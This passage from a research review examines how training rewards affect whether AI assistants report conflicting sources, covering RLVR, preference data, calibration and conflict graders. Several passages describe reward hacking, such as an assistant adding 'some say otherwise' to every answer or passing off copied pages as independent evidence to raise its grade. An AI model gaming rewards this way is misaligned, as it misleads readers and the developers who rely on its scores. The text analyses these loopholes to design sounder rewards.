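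The same narrowing appears in experiments. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of a graph-colouring puzzle with six valid answers. Training made the model more accurate, but its correct answers concentrated on one of the six. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that some RLVR-trained models could still solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

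The effect isn't universal. Karouzos and colleagues studied six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and these kept most of their diversity. These experiments also used mathematics, code and puzzles, where one valid solution is usually enough. A person who asks about fasting needs the benefits and the warning in the same reply, and neither the reward nor the measures of variety test for that. Multi-answer reinforcement learning, which the next section covers, is designed to reward several answers at once.

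Changes in GPT-4's calibration are another hint that later training matters. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Because the charts compare the model only before and after reinforcement learning, they can't separate the effect of rewarding correct answers from the effect of rewarding answers people like. They also measure the model's confidence in its own choices, not how it handles conflicting sources.

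### Telling the causes apart

If missing memory is the cause, omissions should be more common when the second answer is rarer, appear before any preference training, and mostly disappear when the prompt contains both answers. A preference for decisive answers gives no reason to expect this pattern, since it could lead a model to omit a famous dispute as easily as an obscure one, even with both pages in the prompt. ElephantBench fits the prediction about rarity well. The original CONFLICTS results don't fit the prediction about prompts, because the best model often gave one-sided or slanted answers even when its prompt included the conflicting search results.

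If an assistant takes shortcuts when it reads sources, its answer should change when someone reorders the pages or adds copies of one. Raters' dislike of answers that report disagreement would make answers one-sided, but it wouldn't make them depend on which page came first. Shortcuts alone also don't explain why an assistant leaves out the losing side when it can write more than yes or no. If an assistant gives the same single answer however the pages are arranged, shortcuts are unlikely to be the main cause, but a strong prior belief could produce that pattern as well as preference training could.

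If single-answer grading is responsible, omissions should grow during RLVR even in a model without preference training. They should grow most on questions with short answers that software can check, and less on open questions about health or politics. If preference training is responsible, omissions should instead grow when developers train on people's choices, and most on questions where raters prefer a decisive answer.

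Preference training and RLVR also differ in how they treat a reply that picks a side and then mentions the other. An RLVR checker that tests only for the right answer would give "April 4, though one site has May 30" the same score as "April 4". Raters who find the extra clause unhelpful would choose the shorter reply, and training on their choices would make such clauses rarer. If the clauses become rarer during preference training but not during RLVR with this kind of checker, that would suggest the raters' choices are the cause.

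## What training would reward reporting a disagreement?

To encourage an assistant to report disagreements, developers need a reward that rises when the assistant reports a real conflict between sources and falls when it invents one. Researchers have tested several rewards that do part of this, but most are given for listing alternatives or stating confidence, not for telling the reader that sources conflict.

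### Preference data that depends on the sources

Raters can't penalise an answer for omitting a disagreement they don't know about. A developer could show them the source passages next to each pair of answers and tell them how an answer should handle each type of conflict.

Shared instructions would also make raters more consistent. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that when a dataset contains opposite choices between the same two answers, the choices can offset each other in DPO, and training drifts towards the majority's view.

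The mix of answer pairs matters as much as the instructions. If every pair came from a question with a real conflict, the answer reporting the conflict would always win, and a reward model could learn to give high scores to the words "sources disagree" regardless of what the sources contain. To prevent this, a developer could reuse the same two fasting answers but replace the warning with a third passage that supports fasting. The answer that reports no disagreement should then win, because the other describes a warning that isn't in the passages.

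Suppose a share $s$ of the pairs have real conflicts. A reward model that ignores the passages fits the data best if it scores reports higher than flat answers by

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If 80% of the training examples contained real conflicts, the reward model would give every report of a disagreement an extra 1.39 points, whether or not the sources disagreed. With an even split, it would add no extra points and could reduce its error only by checking the passages.

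Some rejected answers in the training pairs should be less obviously bad than a flat "yes". A vague "fasting could possibly help" should lose to an answer that describes the disagreement specifically, and so should an answer that gives a blog post the same weight as a clinical trial. Without such pairs, the reward model might give a high score to any answer that mentions a second view.

A classifier could do much of the labelling in place of people. Random labelling errors would do little harm. If a fifth of the pairs had the wrong winner, the reward model would learn an 80–20 preference for the right behaviour, and training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would still multiply the odds of that behaviour by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Consistent errors are more dangerous. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, missed 28% of the conflicts that Khatri and colleagues planted. If a developer used its labels,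 training would reward the assistant for leaving out the conflicts that are hardest to notice.

### What researchers have built so far

Nobody appears to have published preference data of this kind for conflicts between sources, although a limited search could have missed it. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and a software tool's output, provides weak evidence that raters would favour reporting a disagreement. Two annotators chose the best action for an assistant in 100 scenarios without seeing which side the benchmark treated as correct. They generally preferred reporting the disagreement to silently picking a side. Their agreement was 0.785 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But there were only two annotators, and they labelled types of action, so the result doesn't show how ordinary raters would compare two finished answers.

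Most preference training for knowledge conflicts teaches a model which side to take. *RPO* (2025) treats either the document's answer or the answer from the model's memory as the preferred one. *ERA* (2026) gives extra weight to training examples in which reliable retrieved text contradicts the model's memory, so the model learns when to follow the text and when to decline to answer. Neither method treats an answer that reports both sides as the preferred one.

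An experiment in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) illustrates the risk of always rewarding the same side. The researchers built 1,834 preference pairs that favored the true answer over a false one that appeared in an image of a passage. After DPO, the model relied less on images when the inputs came in one order but even more on text when they came in the other, which suggests that it had partly learned to discount images as a kind of input.

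*PA-RAG* (2024) comes closer to rewarding complete answers. The preferred answer uses documents that together contain every short answer to the question, and the rejected one comes from a prompt with some of those documents removed. A developer could adapt this to conflicts by removing the warning from the fasting passages and asking a model to answer again. This would produce a fluent, realistic one-sided answer to use as the rejected one. But PA-RAG's completeness pairs always favour the fuller answer, so training on them alone would not penalise a model for inventing a conflict.

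The dataset whose labels best fit this purpose is designed for supervised training. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, assembled 943 questions with retrieved documents, including 158 with conflicting opinions. Each training example shows the model how to judge every document, name one of the five conflict types from CONFLICTS, and then write a cited answer or decline because the evidence is insufficient.

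They trained four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 736 other questions. The clearest gain was in correct refusals, where F1 scores rose from 0.43 or lower before training to 0.82 or higher after it. Scores for following the expected behaviour rose by only about 5 points out of 100 on average across eight comparisons, and one model did slightly worse with the longest prompt. Only 109 of the test questions involved conflicting opinions, so the average is weak evidence of how often the trained models report a dispute.

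Training did make the behaviour less dependent on instructions. When the researchers cut the prompt from 1,965 words to 40, the trained models' scores barely changed, while the original models' use of cited evidence collapsed. This stability is valuable because ordinary users don't write long prompts about conflicting sources.

Mishra and colleagues plan to add preference training. They would sample several chains of reasoning for each question and prefer the ones whose document judgements and conflict type match the labels. Some preference pairs would differ only in the conflict type. This avoids relying on an AI judge to assess the answer, but it rewards the model for naming the conflict in its reasoning, which helps a reader only if the answer mentions the conflict too.

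### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, change what a model has to produce. In their multi-answer version of RLVR, the prompt asks for exactly $K$ different answers after a single chain of reasoning, and software compares each one with a set of accepted answers $Y^*$. The reward is the number that match:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]$$

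where the bracketed term is 1 if answer $a_i$ is in the accepted set and 0 if it isn't. Repeating an answer reduces the whole reward to zero. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

This removes the pressure to drop the less likely answer. In the earlier example, where two answers had a 60% and a 40% chance of matching the key, a model with $K = 2$ can give both and match it every time.

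The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each prompt in three settings. In DDXPlus, the model lists plausible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms and history. In HotPotQA-Modified, it answers factual questions about a set of paragraphs from which the researchers removed some of the necessary evidence. In MBPP, it writes short programs. For comparison, the researchers took a model trained to give one answer and either sampled it three times or prompted it for three answers at once.

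| Task and measure | One-answer training, three samples | One-answer training, asked for three | Multi-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, coverage | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| DDXPlus, top answer correct | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| HotPotQA-Modified, coverage | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotPotQA-Modified, top answer correct | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| MBPP, coverage | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| MBPP, top answer correct | 29% | 35% | 49% |

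Coverage measures how many correct answers each set contains. Puri and colleagues define it as a share of the set, but the programming scores go above 1, so the numbers can only be compared safely within a row. Multi-answer training had the best coverage on all three tasks, even when the one-answer model was asked for more answers. On the medical questions, however, it made the first diagnosis less accurate. The set of three answers also took about 43% fewer tokens on those questions than three separate samples.

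To use this for conflicting sources, a developer would need questions with several accepted positions, such as some in NatConfQA. For its question about warming, an answer with only 0.45°C would score 1 and one with both 0.45°C and 0.8°C would score 2, so the model would no longer gain by leaving one out.

But the model would also have to give two answers when only one exists. Asked when the Titanic sailed, it would add a second date and still receive a reward of 1. In the medical results, raising the number of answers requested, $K$, from 2 to 5 lowered the share of diagnoses that were correct from 78% to 62%, even though the number of correct diagnoses roughly doubled.

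Letting the model choose how many answers to give, and subtracting $c$ points for each wrong one, would fix this. An extra answer with probability $p$ of being accepted would then pay only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 0.25, the model should include any answer with more than a 20% chance of being correct. A bare list of two temperatures would still satisfy this reward, so the reward would also need a check that the answer includes the source of each figure and a statement that the sources disagree.

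### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) rewards a model for saying accurately how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence earns an average reward of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. Claiming 60% earns 0.36, the maximum for this answer. If the model instead chose an answer with a 40% chance of being right and reported 40% confidence, it would earn 0.16. The reward therefore favours choosing the most likely answer and reporting confidence accurately.

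Puri and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLVR. The calibration error of the model's answers fell from 0.34 to 0.02 on the medical questions and from 0.48 to 0.13 on the factual ones, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on programming. Accuracy rose by five points on the medical questions and fell by two points on both the factual questions and programming.

A well-calibrated confidence score is useful, but it can't replace telling the reader that sources disagree. An assistant might be 60% confident because two studies contradict each other, because the only relevant page is unclear, or because it recalls only part of the answer. The reader would see the same number in each case and wouldn't know which page to open.

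RLCR prompts the model to analyze its uncertainty, including other approaches that might lead to different answers. A good analysis could describe a conflict between sources. But the reward depends on the answer and the stated confidence, so the model gets no extra reward for explaining the conflict accurately.

The multi-answer version of RLCR trains a model to give a confidence with every answer. One output lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. Readers see the alternatives, but the reward still doesn't penalize filler answers, because a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero has no squared error.

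On the factual questions, the model's confidences tended to add up to 100%, although its three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time. Training didn't correct this. If an assistant behaved the same way with conflicting web pages, it might divide all its confidence between two claims that are both wrong. For the fasting question, "60% safe, 40% unsafe" would be a poor summary even if the numbers were calibrated, because fasting may be safe for some patients and dangerous for others.

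### Rewarding coverage of viewpoints

Disputes about values have no answer key, so a developer could reward Overton pluralism, which means covering the range of reasonable positions on a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. An AI judge could list the reasonable positions and set the reward to the share that an answer conveys, so an answer that conveyed three of four would get 0.75.

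The reward then depends on what is on the list. If the list included "vaccines cause autism", training would reward the assistant for presenting a false claim as a reasonable view. A simple share also gives as much credit to a token sentence about a major position as to a fair account of it.

For political questions, the people who hold each view could supply the reward. In the survey by Stray, Yang and colleagues, a reward equal to the lower of the two sides' approval scores would have scored the balanced answer 0.20 higher than the better one-sided answer. This reward would suit disputes such as school vouchers, but on factual questions it would let people who reject good evidence give accurate answers a low reward.

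Long research reports need a reward with more parts. With a rubric reward, an AI judge scores the report against a checklist, and each item satisfied adds to the reward. The items could include whether the report names the sources that disagree, explains why their results differ, and says which has stronger support. These are the right things to check, but their effect depends on their weight. If handling conflict counts for one item in twenty, leaving a conflict out lowers the reward by 0.05. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, that difference raises a 40% reporting rate to only about 52%, and a modest bias against reporting conflicts elsewhere in the reward could cancel the increase.

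AI judges may also apply such rubrics unreliably. Mishra and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether answers followed the expected behaviour for their conflict type. The panel's agreement with people was only 0.41 (kappa), compared with 0.67 between people. Its agreement was much higher, at 0.79, on whether an answer adopted the right conclusion. An assistant trained on the behaviour scores would be trained partly on the judges' mistakes.

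### Using a conflict grader as the reward

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* reports the most direct test. The researchers first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. Of these, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to a single original source. Another 32 answers ignored a conflict in the search results, and roughly 20 acknowledged one. A reward for correctness would have given all of these answers full marks.

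Their alternative, CSEG, grades an answer in stages and stops at the first failure:

| Grade | Why the grading stopped | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation for the main claim | 0 |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports it | 0.17 |
| 3 | The cited sources are not independent | 0.33 |
| 4 | The answer misses a conflict | 0.50 |
| 5 | It doesn't say which sources disagree, or it misstates a consensus | 0.67 |
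| 6 | It weighs the conflicting sources badly | 0.83 |
| 7 | No failure | 1 |

The researchers trained a small reward model to do this grading, then used it to train Qwen3-8B. They kept the search results fixed, so Qwen3-8B could improve only by writing better answers from the same pages. No part of the reward measured whether the answers were true.

On 512 test questions, the average grade from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after. Most of the visible improvement was in citations. The number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. The number that stopped at a missed conflict rose from 63 to 110, partly because many more answers reached the conflict stage. Among those that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell only slightly, from 39% to 35%.

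Training on this reward clearly changes how a model uses evidence. That change isn't yet good evidence that the model reports more conflicts, because an answer whose sources agree can also get a grade of 5 or 7. The staged design may be part of the reason, since a model that rarely cites two independent sources gets no reward for handling a conflict well and has to learn the earlier stages first.

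The penalty for inventing a conflict is also small. At the conflict stage, the grader can decide that the sources are consistent, that the answer identified a conflict, or that it missed one, but has no option for an answer that made one up. A careful grader might call the sources consistent and then stop the answer at grade 5 for misstating the consensus, so the answer would lose a third of a point. An answer that misses a real conflict loses half a point. Under those penalties, and if the grader has no general bias against reports of conflict, an assistant should report any conflict with more than a 40% chance of being real. If the grader accepts the invented conflict, the answer loses nothing. The trained reward models became very good at checking whether answers attribute a real disagreement to its sources, but they remained weakest at judging statements of consensus.

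The researchers describe a check for one kind of cheating. If all the support for a claim comes from one original source, no honest answer can get more than grade 3. A higher grade means that either the grader made a mistake or the assistant had learned to present copies as independent evidence. A developer could test for invented conflicts in a similar way, by including questions whose sources fully agree. Any reward for reporting a dispute on those questions would be a sign of cheating.

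They also found that documents inserted to create conflicts can be easy to detect. Before they matched the style of the inserted pages to that of the real ones, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length found 90.5% of the insertions with no false alarms. A reward model trained on such data could learn to spot fake pages instead of contradictions.

### Why true and false reports both need a score

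If training rewarded only the detection of real conflicts, an assistant would do best by always reporting one. Suppose sources conflict on 250 of 1,000 questions. One assistant never reports a conflict and another always does. A third reports 80% of the real conflicts and wrongly reports one on 10% of the other questions.

| Assistant | Real conflicts reported | Conflicts invented | Total errors |
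|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Always reports | 250 | 750 | 750 |
| Reports selectively | 200 | 75 | 125 |

The selective assistant scores highest only when the reward penalizes both missed conflicts and invented ones. The second assistant scores highest if the reward counts only the real conflicts reported, and the first does if it penalizes only invented conflicts.

If a judge accepts a vague phrase like "some say otherwise" as a report of disagreement, an assistant can exploit the reward even more easily by adding that phrase to every answer without reading the sources. The judge should therefore require each side's claim and its source, then check both against the retrieved pages. A judge that reads only the answer, as the CONFLICTS judge did, would still accept fluent but false accounts.

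Other metrics also have loopholes. ConflictScore, which counts the claims that some documents support and others contradict, gives a perfect score to an answer that avoids every disputed claim. "Fasting means going without food for a period" would score very well. Conflict recall, the measure for NatConfQA, would give that answer a low score but doesn't penalize reporting extra conflicts. Training on either metric alone would probably make that metric less useful as a measure.

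False balance is harder to catch because the conflict is real. An answer could accurately say that a blog post disputes two large trials, or it could say that "experts are divided". A check that only looks for a mention of both sides would reward these answers equally. CSEG's sixth stage addresses this by checking whether the answer properly weighs the sources' authority and date. A developer could also include training pairs in which both answers report the conflict but only one represents the balance of evidence correctly.

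The CONFLICTS results allow a rough estimate of how much false reports of disagreement matter in everyday use. When Cattan and colleagues had Gemini classify the conflict before answering, its success rose by 37.1 points on conflicting opinions but fell by 3.7 points when the sources agreed. The fall is small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, it means the extra step would cause more failures than it prevented if fewer than about 9% of questions had conflicting opinions and the sources agreed on the rest. Classifying and answering in one step lowered success by 7.4 points when the sources agreed, which raises the break-even point to 18%. Testing a reward only on controversial questions would not reveal these losses.

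### Can training teach a report that the model almost never writes?

Even a perfect reward can't teach an assistant to report disagreements if the assistant never reports one during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this problem in a small puzzle world where they could control how rare the right action was.

In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. A failed try with the key returns the same message, "nothing", whether the key has jammed or the lock has changed, so the model has to choose how many times to try the key before switching to the hammer. The researchers trained tiny language models on 9 million games by a player that followed Bayes' rule, then trained them further with a reward for winning.

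Before reward training, the models' choices roughly matched the probabilities. After two failed attempts on a lock that changes 5% of the time, there is a 57% chance that the lock has changed, and the models chose the hammer 56% of the time. Reward training raised this to 77%. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, it reduced how often they chose the hammer from 22% to 10%. Rewarding results replaced well-calibrated choices with more decisive ones, and single-answer rewards would be expected to have much the same effect when sources conflict.

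When the hammer was rare in the original games, this training often failed. If the models had seen the player switch after two failures in about 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. If they had seen it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. The hammer became even rarer in those 90 runs because the key kept winning most games.

Before training, one number predicted which runs would succeed. The model makes $N$ attempts at each problem, and these form a group. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of using the hammer at the right time and winning, then over $G$ groups the expected number with at least one such success is

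$$G\left(1 - (1-q)^N\right)$$

About one in ten runs learned to switch when this number was 10, about half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

If the same threshold applied to disagreement reports, the number of questions needed would depend heavily on how often the assistant wrote good reports at the start of training. With eight attempts per question, an assistant that wrote a good report 10% of the time would need about 60 questions with real conflicts to reach 35 successful groups. At 1%, it would need about 450, and at 0.1%, about 4,400. If only one training question in ten had a conflict, it would need ten times as many training questions in total. These figures are only illustrative, because the threshold comes from models with at most 85 million parameters playing simple games, and even there it changed with the training settings.

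Many current assistants probably report disagreements often enough that rarity isn't the main obstacle to training. The best model in the original CONFLICTS study already handled more than a third of the questions with conflicting opinions correctly, so training would have plenty of good answers to reward. Rarity is a more serious problem for models that almost always give a single answer, as in the tests with planted statements, and it could also be a problem on particular subjects.

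More practice helped in the puzzles. At a level of rarity where no run had succeeded, four to eight times as much training taught 15 of 20 runs to switch. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the successes from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. Restarting from the original model was worse than continuing. Runs that learned any of the nine rules usually learned all of them. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some but not all. That is encouraging, because if it carries over to assistants, a habit learned on health questions might extend to other subjects.

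A faster solution is to make reports of disagreement more common before reinforcement learning starts. Developers could train the model on good examples first, or prompt it to identify conflicts during training and gradually remove the instruction. DPO needs a similar start, even though it doesn't require the model to write the preferred answer itself. *RPO* argues that a model can still favour the rejected answer after DPO if it favoured that answer by a wide margin beforehand.

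### Systems that leave the writing model unchanged

A developer can also add steps around an existing model. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, present such a system.

ConflictRAG compares the retrieved documents in pairs before the model writes anything. Five documents make 10 pairs, and the nine or so in CONFLICTS would make 36. A small classifier checks each pair and passes uncertain cases to a language model. For factual conflicts, the system then ranks the sources by qualities such as authority and date. For outdated information it favours the newest source, and for differences of opinion it presents every view with its source.

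ConflictRAG uses a trained classifier and has GPT-4o-mini write the answers without further training. On three sets of questions, its answers were correct 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more often than the same model's answers to a single prompt to find and resolve conflicts. Part of this advantage may come from the judge giving higher grades to structured answers. After Wang and colleagues removed the conflict notes from ConflictRAG's answers and graded them again, at least 3.1 points of the advantage remained.

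The system found 85.6% of the conflicts that GPT-4o had planted in a test set, and when it flagged a conflict, it was right 92.1% of the time. It did worst on differences of opinion, the type of conflict that most needs reporting. It was also weakest at recognising this type, and only 60.4% of its answers to these questions were correct, compared with 76.6% when there was no conflict.

In one test in *ConflictRAG*, removing the step that tells the reader about conflicts lowered the system's transparency score from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5, but lowered correctness by only 1.3 points. Training that rewards only correctness would therefore barely penalize an assistant for leaving out a disagreement.

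Wang and colleagues also propose an overall score, CARS, that gives a quarter of its weight to detecting conflicts and another quarter to resolving them. They acknowledge that it favours systems with separate steps for these tasks and recommend it only for diagnosis. That bias would also make it a poor training reward, because a model could raise its score by adding the expected labels to its answers.

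MADAM-RAG, which Han Wang, Prasad and colleagues presented in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), uses a debate instead. It gives each document to a separate copy of a language model, which answers from that document alone. The copies then respond to one another over several rounds, and a final step combines the results. A minority source is therefore considered even when several other pages repeat the opposite claim. However, the debate requires many model calls. Nine documents and three rounds would take 27 before the final answer. A copy that defends a bad page could also still create false balance.

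Some methods need only a prompt. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes one in which the model lists candidate answers with explanations, then reasons about them before replying. Developers could also look for signs of conflict inside the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports that, for most types of conflict, a measure of internal activity could rank a conflicting input above a consistent one more than 85% of the time. A developer could use such a signal to decide when to run a slower check, instead of running a debate on every question.

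These systems are easier to inspect and correct than trained behavior, and a developer can add them to a model without access to its weights. But they make each answer slower and more expensive, and they fail whenever the detector misses a conflict or the writing model's answer doesn't reflect the warning. Training costs more at the start, but the stable results with Mishra and colleagues' 40-word prompt suggest that it could make reporting disagreements the default.

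The two approaches can also be combined. A developer could run a slow, careful system on a large set of past searches, have people check a sample of its decisions, and use the results to build balanced preference pairs. The assistant would then learn from comparisons that would be impractical to make for every live question.
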